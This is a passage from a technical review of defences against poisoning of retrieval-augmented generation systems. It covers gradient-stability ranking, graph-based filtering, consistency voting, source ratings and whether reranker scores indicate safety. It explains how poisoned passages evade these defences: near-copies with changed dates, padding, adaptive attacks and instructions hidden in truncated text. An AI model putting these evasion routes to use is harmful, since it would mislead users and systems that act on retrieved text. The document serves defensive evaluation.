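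$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\left\lVert \frac{1}{R}\sum_r g_r \right\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r \lVert g_r \rVert^2}}$$

If each gradient is a single number, four runs giving 1, 1, 1 and 1 produce a Rep of 1. Runs giving 3, 0, 3 and 0 have a mean of 1.5 and a denominator of 2.12, so Rep falls to 0.71. The penalty is −log Rep, which is 0 in the stable case and 0.35 in the unstable one. ProGRank subtracts this penalty from the passage's similarity score, along with a second penalty that depends on the runs that deviate most from the average.

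The ProGRank defence was tested against three gradient-based attacks on three datasets, with 50 clean passages per query. Without a defence, the attack success rate, as judged by a language model, averaged between 76% and 91%, depending on the dataset. With ProGRank, it was 0% on all three datasets. Attacks designed to evade ProGRank raised it only to between 1.6% and 3.4%.

But some of the published figures are doubtful. Under a different success rule, the MS MARCO rates for the three attacks are 0%, 1.1% and 0%, which average 0.4%, but the paper's average is 3.3%. Several standard deviations also match what ten yes-or-no outcomes would produce, although the test was meant to use about 80 questions per dataset.

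The defence can also hurt ordinary search. On unpoisoned HotpotQA questions, the answers' F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.44 to 0.30. Answers also got slightly worse on MS MARCO but improved on Natural Questions. The size of the penalties may explain the losses, since the similarity score only ranges from −1 to 1 while the second penalty alone can approach 6. A factor called the gate is meant to concentrate the penalties on high-scoring passages, but it barely separates them from low-scoring ones. It would be 0.57 for a passage 0.3 above the reference similarity and 0.43 for one 0.3 below. A legitimate passage with an unstable match could therefore lose many places.

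ProGRank took 4.7 seconds per query on average. Yin, Qi and Cheng don't claim that all poisoned passages are unstable, and there is no obvious reason why passage D would be, since it matches the query through the same ordinary words as an honest history of the bridge.

### Comparing the candidates with one another

Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, start from the observation that poisoned passages often resemble the query more than they resemble other passages on the subject. GRADA retrieves ten candidates, links them in a graph and keeps the five with the highest scores. The weight of the link between passages *i* and *j* is

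$$w_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; \text{sim}(i,j) - \alpha\,[\text{sim}(i,q)+\text{sim}(j,q)]\big)$$

with α = 0.4. Passages gain from resembling each other and lose from resembling the query. GRADA then spreads scores through the graph as PageRank does on the web, with these weights in place of hyperlinks:

$$s_i = \frac{0.15}{N} + 0.85\sum_j \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{jk}}\,s_j$$

Suppose a search about the Forth Bridge returns three accurate passages and one false passage with the query pasted in front. In this invented example, the accurate passages have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.5 to the query. The false passage has a similarity of 0.9 to the query and 0.6 to each accurate passage.

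A link between two honest passages then has weight 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40, while a link to the false passage has weight 0.6 − 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.04. Each honest passage has links worth 0.84 in total, so it sends only 0.04/0.84, or about 5%, of the score it passes on to the false one. If *h* is the score of each honest passage and *f* the score of the false one,

$$f = 0.0375 + 0.85\cdot 3h\cdot\frac{0.04}{0.84}, \qquad 3h+f=1$$

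This gives *h* = 0.308 and *f* = 0.075, so the false passage comes last by a wide margin.

GRADA also worked well in Zheng and colleagues' own tests, where each question had one poisoned passage. With GPT-3.5-Turbo answering, it reduced PoisonedRAG's ASR from 55.7% to 3.0% on Natural Questions and from 46.5% to 8.5% on MS MARCO, and added only about 0.05 seconds per query. An ordinary reranker, BGE-reranker, lowered the ASR only to 46.5% on Natural Questions and kept the poisoned passage in the top five every time. This reduction is closer to the modest effect in *SilentRetrieval* than to the large reductions that Nie and colleagues reported.

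On unpoisoned questions, GRADA slightly improved accuracy on Natural Questions but lowered it from 64.3% to 50.0% on HotpotQA. With Llama-3.1-70B, HotpotQA accuracy fell from 60.0% to 32.0%. HotpotQA's questions require facts from two documents, which may cover different subjects, so a necessary document can look as isolated as a poisoned one.

GRADA succeeds partly because poisoned passages closely resemble the query, often by containing the question itself. On HotpotQA, comparing passages without the query penalty reduced the ASR only from 59% to between 45% and 49%, while adding the penalty cut it to 10%. In Zheng and colleagues' own experiment, deleting the question from poisoned passages that had already been retrieved raised the average ASR from 54.3% to 59.3%, so attackers would lose little by leaving it out. GRADA also stopped most attacks of two kinds that use gradient-chosen tokens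 instead of the pasted question, cutting their ASR on Natural Questions from 55.0% to 4.0% and from 88.7% to 0%. But attackers choose those tokens to make a passage more similar to the query, so the penalty can still work. Zheng and colleagues did not test GRADA against PoisonedRAG passages with the question deleted, or against any attack designed to evade it.

### Several false passages, or few honest ones

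The table extends the worked example. The false passages now have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. Where the attacker leaves out the question, each false passage is a close copy of an honest one with the date changed, so its similarity is 0.8 to the honest passages and 0.5 to the query.

| Honest passages | False passages | Question pasted in? | Score of each honest passage | Score of each false passage |
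|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.308 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | No | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.191 | 0.142 |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | 0.197 | 0.202 |
| 3 | 3 | No | 0.157 | 0.177 |

A single copy with a changed date gets the same score as the honest passages. The graph measures shared wording, not agreement about facts, and the two versions share nearly all their words. When the attacker supplies several such passages, they raise one another's scores above those of the honest ones. Even with the question pasted in, three false passages outscore two honest ones.

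Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that GRADA assumes poisoned passages are a minority. It therefore retrieves twice as many candidates as it keeps, so that five poisoned passages would make up at most half of the candidates. When half the candidates were poisoned, GRADA removed only 38% of the poisoned passages, so about three of the five passages that reached the language model were poisoned.

Retrieving more candidates helps only if the extra ones are relevant, and many questions have few relevant passages. Passages about other bridges would add little support for the honest histories of this one.

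Other filters assume the opposite and treat a tight group of similar passages as suspicious, as *InceptionRAG* (2026) notes of one such defence. These filters are suited to catching an attacker who plants several near-copies. In Kumar and Sahaym's test on Natural Questions, TrustRAG's first stage, which groups passages by similarity, missed none of PoisonedRAG's passages. It missed only 7% after the question pasted into those passages was removed.

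With the same fixed thresholds, it also rejected 15% of the clean passages there, 1% of those in a medical collection and 67% of those in a financial one. When Kumar and Sahaym used shuffled words to pad the poisoned passages in the medical collection to a normal length, TrustRAG's miss rate rose from 0% to 83%.

Attackers can also make their passages less alike, though this may weaken the attack. *CleanBase* (2026), which presents a detector for groups of similar malicious documents, reports that this lowered the ASR of one version of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions from 90% to 60%, even with no defence in place. Combining GRADA with a group detector might therefore make attacks harder, because malicious passages would have to avoid being either isolated or too alike. But a single false passage modelled closely on an honest one could still get past both, because it resembles an honest passage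 and belongs to no suspicious group.

Nie and colleagues report a similar weakness in defences that check passages for consistency, including TrustRAG. Their CRCP attack needed only one fluent passage that ranked first. The problems with their other figures are a reason for some caution, but the result is consistent with the calculation above.

### How thoroughly researchers tested each defence

| Defence | Adaptive attack | Clean passages rejected | Tests outside the training domain |
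|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (combined) | Partly: edits used the trained model's scores, but insertions did not adapt | Rejects none; ranking quality rose from 61.5 to 62.4 | Ranking quality only; resistance tested on MS MARCO |
| CertDR | Guarantee covers any permitted synonym swap, but no added text | Rejects none | Each query needs its own certificate |
| Perplexity filter | SilentRetrieval and similar attacks keep perplexity low by design | 0–0.5% | Four collections, with the limit reset for each; missed 6–100% of poison |
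| CEG-RAG | None mentioned in its summary | "Very low", with no figure | Three question-answering datasets; no transfer test mentioned in its summary |
| ProGRank | Yes; ASR of 1.6–3.4%, gradient-based attacks only | No rate given; HotpotQA F1 fell from 0.44 to 0.30 | No training; three question-answering datasets |
| GRADA | No | No rate given; HotpotQA accuracy fell from 64.3% to 50.0% | No training; three question-answering datasets |
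| TrustRAG, first stage | Padding raised its miss rate from 0% to 83% | 1–67% | No training; four collections |

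## Should a reranker score be used as a safety signal?

An operator with none of these defences still has the reranker's score, and might treat a high score as a sign that a passage is safe. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the system uses the score.

| What the system does | What must be true of the score |
|---|---|
| Puts passages in order | For one query, a higher score means a more relevant passage |
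| Drops passages below a threshold | The same number means the same thing for every query |
| Trusts passages above the threshold | Poisoned passages pass less often than genuine ones |
| Acts on those passages, for example by paying a refund | Almost no poisoned passage passes, even when an attacker tries hard |

Developers build rerankers to rank passages, and they warn in their documentation against treating the scores as much more than a ranking. Trusting a passage or acting on it also requires an assumption about what attackers can do.

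### What the numbers mean

A cross-encoder's last layer produces a raw score with no natural unit. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, gives −10 to 10 as a reasonable range for its MS MARCO rerankers. Many systems convert the raw score *x* to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

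The web page for BAAI's *bge-reranker-v2-m3*, a popular open reranker, gives example scores for the query "what is panda?". A sentence describing the giant panda has a raw score of 5.26, which becomes 0.995 on a 0-to-1 scale. The text "hi" has a raw score of −8.19, which becomes 0.0003.

The sigmoid's outputs look like probabilities, and Microsoft's *BAAI/bge-reranker-v2-m3*, a guide to running the model of that name on its cloud service, calls them probabilities. A score works as a probability only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the passages scoring 0.8 are relevant. The sigmoid keeps the passages in the same order, as any increasing function would, but it doesn't ensure calibration.

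The function used to convert a reranker's raw scores to numbers between 0 and 1 can change which passages pass a threshold. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Recommended logit normalization*, a user asked Tom Aarsen how to convert the scores of a reranker he had released. Aarsen replied that he cares more about the ranking than the scores. For anyone who wants numbers between 0 and 1, he suggested dividing the raw scores by 5 before applying the sigmoid, because the plain sigmoid pushes many of them close to 0 or 1. He gave raw scores for seven passages and the question "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" The table adds the plain sigmoid values.

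| Passage about | Raw score | Plain sigmoid | Divided by 5, then sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 11.75 | 0.99999 | 0.914 |
| Saturn, "sometimes mistaken for the Red Planet" | 9.38 | 0.9999 | 0.867 |
| Jupiter and its red spot | 4.72 | 0.991 | 0.719 |
| Pluto | 4.25 | 0.986 | 0.699 |
| Venus | 3.67 | 0.975 | 0.676 |
| Information retrieval | −4.44 | 0.012 | 0.291 |
| Artificial intelligence | −4.91 | 0.007 | 0.273 |

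With a threshold of 0.9, five passages pass in one column and only Mars passes in the other. Both columns are valid because they come from the same model and rank the passages in the same order.

### Why a threshold doesn't stay put

The same score can also mean different things for different queries. Cohere's *Best Practices for using Rerank*, written for customers of the company's commercial rerankers, describes the score as "query dependent" and recommends relying mainly on the rank. One cause may be the training loss given earlier, which compares a marked passage with the others for the same query. If the model adds a constant *c* to all of those scores, the loss doesn't change:

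$$-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)+c}}{\sum_{d} e^{s(q,d)+c}} = -\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{\sum_{d} e^{s(q,d)}}$$

A model trained this way could add 5 points to every passage's score for one query but not another without increasing its training loss. Nogueira and Cho's loss avoids this problem by tying scores to fixed targets, but those targets still represent relevance rather than safety.

In *What threshold should I use when filtering those irrelevant passages out*, a question on the BAAI model's discussion page, shaunxu describes choosing a threshold of 0.5 because the panda examples separated so cleanly. On a query about grain production in government reports, the passage that seemed strongly related then scored 0.21, so the threshold would have dropped all three candidates. This is one anecdote, and the low score is defensible because the passage said the reports covered grain but gave no production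 figure.

Software updates can also change the scores. Microsoft warned in its cloud search documentation, *Semantic ranking in Azure AI Search*, that its reranker's score distribution would change from 14 July 2023 and that only testing could show the effect. Pinecone, which hosts other companies' rerankers, announced that from 1 August 2026 it would automatically send requests for one Cohere model to its successor. The new model returns different scores, so Pinecone advised customers with fixed thresholds to set them again. A customer who missed the notice would have kept a threshold set for the old model's scores.

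Cohere recommends setting a threshold by scoring 30 to 50 typical queries, each paired with a document that is only just relevant, and using the average score as a guide. This is a sensible way to find where relevance becomes doubtful, although a threshold set at the average would probably reject about half of such borderline documents. The procedure includes no poisoned documents, so it can't measure how many of them would pass.

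A high score may be based on only part of the text that reaches the language model. Cohere's newest rerankers cut each document to 4,096 tokens by default. Microsoft's ranker, according to a newer version of the company's page, scores a summary of up to 2,048 tokens built from parts of the document. If a system scores the shortened text but passes on the whole document, an attacker can put an instruction in the part the reranker never processed. Microsoft gives its top score, 4.0, to a document that is highly relevant and answers the question completely, a description that also fits passage D, the false history of the Forth Bridge.

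### How many of the passing passages are poisoned?

Suppose that all these problems were solved and a threshold had a stable meaning. Whether passing it is evidence of safety would still depend on how often poisoned passages pass compared with genuine ones. If *a* is the share of poisoned passages that pass and *g* is the share of genuine ones, then

$$\frac{\text{poisoned}}{\text{genuine}}\ \text{after the threshold} \;=\; \frac{\text{poisoned}}{\text{genuine}}\ \text{before it}\;\times\;\frac{a}{g}$$

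The table works this out for an invented set of 100,000 candidates, of which 1 in 1,000 is poisoned.

| Case | Genuine passages that pass | Poisoned passages that pass | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 99,900 | 100 | 0.10% |
| Static attack (*g* = 20%, *a* = 10%) | 19,980 | 10 | 0.05% |
| Adaptive attack (*g* = 20%, *a* = 80%) | 19,980 | 80 | 0.40% |
| Adaptive attack, higher threshold (*g* = 5%, *a* = 60%) | 4,995 | 60 | 1.19% |

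The threshold halves the poisoned share under the static attack, so a passage that passes is somewhat safer than a random candidate. Under the adaptive attack, however, a passage that passes the same threshold is four times as likely to be poisoned as a random candidate. The rejected passages are the safer group in that case, with a poisoned share of 0.025%.

Raising the threshold reduces the number of poisoned passages that get through from 80 to 60, but nearly triples their share of all the passages that get through. A strict threshold can therefore send fewer poisoned passages to the language model while making a high score even weaker evidence that a passage is safe.

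Better calibration wouldn't help, because the attacker controls *a*. Even if an operator measured both rates carefully on last month's traffic and found that passing was good evidence of safety, that conclusion would fail as soon as someone began writing passages designed to pass the reranker.

The end-to-end test on product listings described earlier gives a rough estimate of the real *a*/*g* ratio. Five of the ten candidates passed the cut-off in each search. Listings with gradient-based text passed about 5% of the time, so the other nine each passed about 55% of the time on average, and *a*/*g* was about 0.1. The ratio was about 0.7 for listings with injected instructions and about 1.5 for those with CORE-reason's mock analyses. Passing was therefore strong evidence that a listing did not contain gradient-based text, but weak evidence that it did contain a mock analysis.

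An average over all queries also does not show how attackers concentrate their effort. If an attacker plants one of the 20 candidates for a single question, then at the pass rates from the adaptive case, 3.8 genuine passages and 0.8 poisoned ones would pass on average. About 17% of the passing passages for that question would be poisoned, even if the figure for the whole system stayed at 0.4%.

### Treating search rank as a sign of reliability

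The strongest argument for using rank as a safety signal comes from web search, where rank reflects more than a page's text. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that search engines have been refined for over two decades to favour credible sources, so an attacker will find it harder to take the first position than the fiftieth. This is plausible partly because search engines can use links, the evidence behind TrustRank. ReliabilityRAG combines search rank with a search for documents that agree with one another.

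1. The language model answers the question once for each retrieved document, using only that document. The system drops documents that yield "I don't know".
2. A second model, trained for natural language inference (NLI), estimates whether each pair of answers is contradictory.
3. The system draws a graph with a link between every two documents whose answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest group of documents with no links inside it, known as a maximum independent set. If several groups tie, it picks the one with the higher-ranked documents.
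5. The language model answers the question again from that group alone.

Suppose five documents about the Forth Bridge give the years 1890, 1890, 1890, 1910 and 1910. The largest group without a contradiction is the first three, so the model doesn't receive the two false documents in the final step. If there were four documents, giving 1910, 1910, 1890 and 1890 in order of rank, the two groups would tie and the system would choose the higher-ranked pair, which is false.

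If the NLI model made no errors, the method would work whenever fewer than half of the documents were poisoned. The honest documents would form one group with no contradictions, and any group containing a poisoned document would have to exclude every honest one.

Shen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an imperfect NLI model. Suppose that at most a fifth of the *k* documents are poisoned, that *m* are honest, and that the NLI model's errors are independent. Let ε₁ be the rate at which it finds false contradictions between honest documents, and ε₂ the rate at which it misses real ones between an honest and a poisoned document. If

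$$\varepsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m} \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

for some small constants μ (below ½) and δ (below 1), then the chance that the chosen group contains a poisoned document shrinks exponentially as *k* grows.

These conditions are strict about false contradictions. With 20 documents, four of them poisoned, and μ = ¼, the NLI model may miss up to about 25% of the real contradictions but may find false ones in no more than 1.6% of honest pairs, a limit that tightens as the number of documents grows. The NLI model in the experiments was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These tests don't measure ε₁ and ε₂ directly, since comparing "1890" with "1910" is easier than comparing many sentence pairs, but they give no assurance that the model meets the limits.

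Simulations are more informative for short lists. Shen and colleagues assumed false contradictions in 5% of honest pairs and missed contradictions in 20% or 40% of mixed pairs. Poisoned documents almost never entered a largest group until they made up about three of 10 documents, or about seven of 20.

The guarantee assumes a limit on the number of poisoned documents, whatever their rank. In this version of the method, rank matters only when groups tie. Most of the method's protection comes from majority agreement.

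### How well it worked

The table shows the percentage of questions from Natural Questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly when one of the ten retrieved documents contained an injected instruction. RobustRAG, an earlier defence, also answers from each document separately, then combines the keywords of the answers.

| System | No attack | Attack in first place | Attack in tenth place |
|---|---|---|---|
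| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

ReliabilityRAG recovered most of the accuracy lost to attacks and barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack. It also worked for longer texts. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies without a defence, a malicious passage ranked tenth cut the quality score from 81 to 9.8 out of 100. With ReliabilityRAG, the score was 79. With the smaller Mistral-7B model, the defence raised the typical time per query from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

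In one robustness test, Shen and colleagues reversed the result of each contradiction check with a probability of 50%, which made the results random. With Mistral-7B and the attacker's document in tenth place, accuracy on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, was 12% without a defence, 60% with the normal method and 51% with the random results. Most of the improvement in this case therefore did not depend on detecting contradictions. Choosing a smaller group of documents probably left out the attacker's document by chance in many cases, and ties favoured documents higher up the list.

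For longer lists, a second version uses rank much more directly. It draws 20 random pairs of documents from the top 50, answers the question from each pair, and checks whether the answers agree. Each document is weighted 10% lower than the one above it, so the top document has a 10% chance in each draw and the last has about 0.06%.

In this version, the attack success rate on RealtimeQA fell from about 22% when the attacker's document ranked first to about 1% when it ranked fiftieth. The sampling weights explain much of that fall, because a document ranked fiftieth would appear in at least one of the 20 pairs for only about 2% of queries. When the attacker's document ranked first, RobustRAG and another earlier defence had lower attack success rates than ReliabilityRAG.

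### When the rank comes from the text alone

Shen and colleagues retrieved documents with Google Search, but the result snippets were often cut off, so they reordered the results with a text reranker, mxbai-rerank-large-v2. The order used as evidence of reliability therefore came from a model whose only inputs were the query and the text. The researchers then inserted each attack by replacing the document at a chosen position, so the reranker did not determine where the attacker's text ranked.

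The experiments show that ReliabilityRAG works well when an attacker's document has a low rank, but they don't test whether such a document would get one. The false health documents described earlier outranked about 90% of the helpful ones on average, so a text reranker would probably put passages like these near the top, where the sampling version of ReliabilityRAG gives them the most weight.

The second version's guarantee shows how much this matters. If η is the total weight of the poisoned documents, a pair contains none of them with probability (1−η)². With 20 pairs, the chance that at least half of the pairs are clean is at least

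$$1-\exp\left(-40\left[(1-\eta)^2-\tfrac12\right]^2\right)$$

provided (1−η)² is above ½. If three of the 50 documents are poisoned and they rank last, the formula gives more than 99.9%. If they rank first, it gives 3%. This is a lower bound and not a forecast, but the guarantee practically disappears although the number of poisoned documents is the same. With one poisoned document in first place it is 98%, and with two at the top it is 62%.

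Even the 98% looks optimistic compared with the results. When the attacker's document ranked first, the final selection included it for 61% of RealtimeQA queries. Irrelevant documents probably account for much of the gap. On average, only 26% of the documents for a RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer word for word. Pairs without useful information drop out as "I don't know", so poisoned pairs make up a larger share of those that remain.

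The method also relies on poisoned documents giving a different answer. Passage C, which contains a hotel advertisement, gives the correct year and doesn't contradict the other passages. Shen and colleagues tested one adaptive attack, in which the document told the model to answer "A or B", with A the correct answer and B the false one. When the document ranked first, this raised its selection rate from 61% to 72% of queries, but accuracy didn't fall, because the model often chose A. They acknowledge but did not test another possible attack, in which a document behaves normally when the model processes it alone and differently when others are present.

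A web-based system could avoid part of the problem by keeping two rankings, the reranker's for relevance and the search engine's original order for reliability. For company documents, which have no such order, Shen and colleagues suggest using how often people open a file, the author's seniority, and when the file was last updated. Seniority is hard to fake if it comes from the company's own records. Favouring recent updates would help a newly planted file, and an attacker could raise a file's open count by opening it repeatedly.

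### Multiplying relevance by a source rating

A simpler way to add provenance is to multiply each passage's score by a rating for its source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tried this on 120 health documents, 10 of which the researchers had written to mislead. They set the ratings by their own judgement rather than learning them from data, giving peer-reviewed papers 0.95, government pages 0.90, user-generated text 0.40 and AI-generated text 0.30, with other sources in between. The system took the 15 passages most similar to the query, multiplied each similarity score by the source rating, and kept the top five.

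The share of relevant passages in the top five rose from 48% to 72% across ten test queries. The share of misleading passages fell only from 32% to 28%, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 places. It fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. With so few queries, a split of four against two could easily occur by chance, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon describe their results as exploratory.

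The misleading documents were all labelled "AI-generated" or "user-generated", which favoured the method. The method could still make matters worse because it also pushes down honest documents with low ratings. A misleading user post rated 0.40 can then overtake an honest page of unknown origin rated 0.35. An attacker who can choose the label has a much easier route, since marking a false document as peer-reviewed would give it a higher rating. The researchers found that documents with such forged labels were harder to suppress.

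This formula works with positive similarity scores, but raw cross-encoder scores can be negative. Multiplying −8 by a low source rating of 0.30 gives −2.4, which moves the untrusted passage up. A plain sigmoid makes the scores positive, but many relevant passages then score above 0.97, so the source rating would determine nearly all of their ranking relative to each other.

### Rules for using the score

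A reranker score is useful for limiting the language model's exposure to adversarial passages. Passing the model five passages instead of fifty gives an attacker fewer places to fill, and a score threshold can remove weak matches that would otherwise be included just to reach five. An operator should set the threshold using the system's own queries and reset it whenever the reranker changes, because scores have no fixed meaning. The limits shouldn't be so strict that only one passage remains, since accurate passages can contradict a false one only if they also reach the model.

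A reranker score should never authorize an action. Suppose a customer-service assistant that can pay refunds retrieves a passage saying that refunds under £500 need no receipt, and the reranker gives it a score of 0.99. The score measures only how well the passage matches the question, and an attacker who wanted refunds would write one that matched just as well. The payment should depend on something the attacker can't write, such as the customer's order record or an employee's approval.

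Checks on provenance and injected instructions should stay separate from the relevance score, and each should be able to exclude a passage on its own. If the system multiplies the scores together, high relevance can make up for low trust. For example, a planted user post with a relevance of 0.99 and a source rating of 0.40 scores 0.396, which beats the 0.38 of a peer-reviewed paper with a relevance of 0.40 and a rating of 0.95. That may be acceptable for choosing what to show a reader, but not if the passage could influence a payment. The injection check also needs to cover all the text the language model receives, including any that was truncated from the reranker's input.

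Source labels must come from the system's own records. Cohere's rerankers accept text with fields such as author and date, which can improve relevance, but the reranker treats these fields as more text, and an attacker who fills in the author field can enter a respected name.

Unusual scores are worth monitoring. A new document that suddenly ranks first for many unrelated queries may contain text that redefines relevance, since that kind of injection works for any query. A large jump from the first-stage rank to the reranked position is also suspicious. Raw scores are better for this purpose than sigmoid values, which can be almost identical for raw scores of 5 and 12. But a false answer written for one question would trigger neither alarm, and a change of model could trigger both for thousands of legitimate documents.

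Testing should cover the whole system and include attackers who know how it works. Operators can estimate *g* from ordinary traffic, but they can learn *a* only by adding poisoned documents to the collection and trying to get their passages through. They should count both the poisoned passages that pass and any harm in the final answer or action. Small tests can be falsely reassuring. If none of 50 adaptive attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 6%, because at that rate all 50 would fail about one time in twenty. An attacker who can make hundreds of attempts at that rate would probably succeed.
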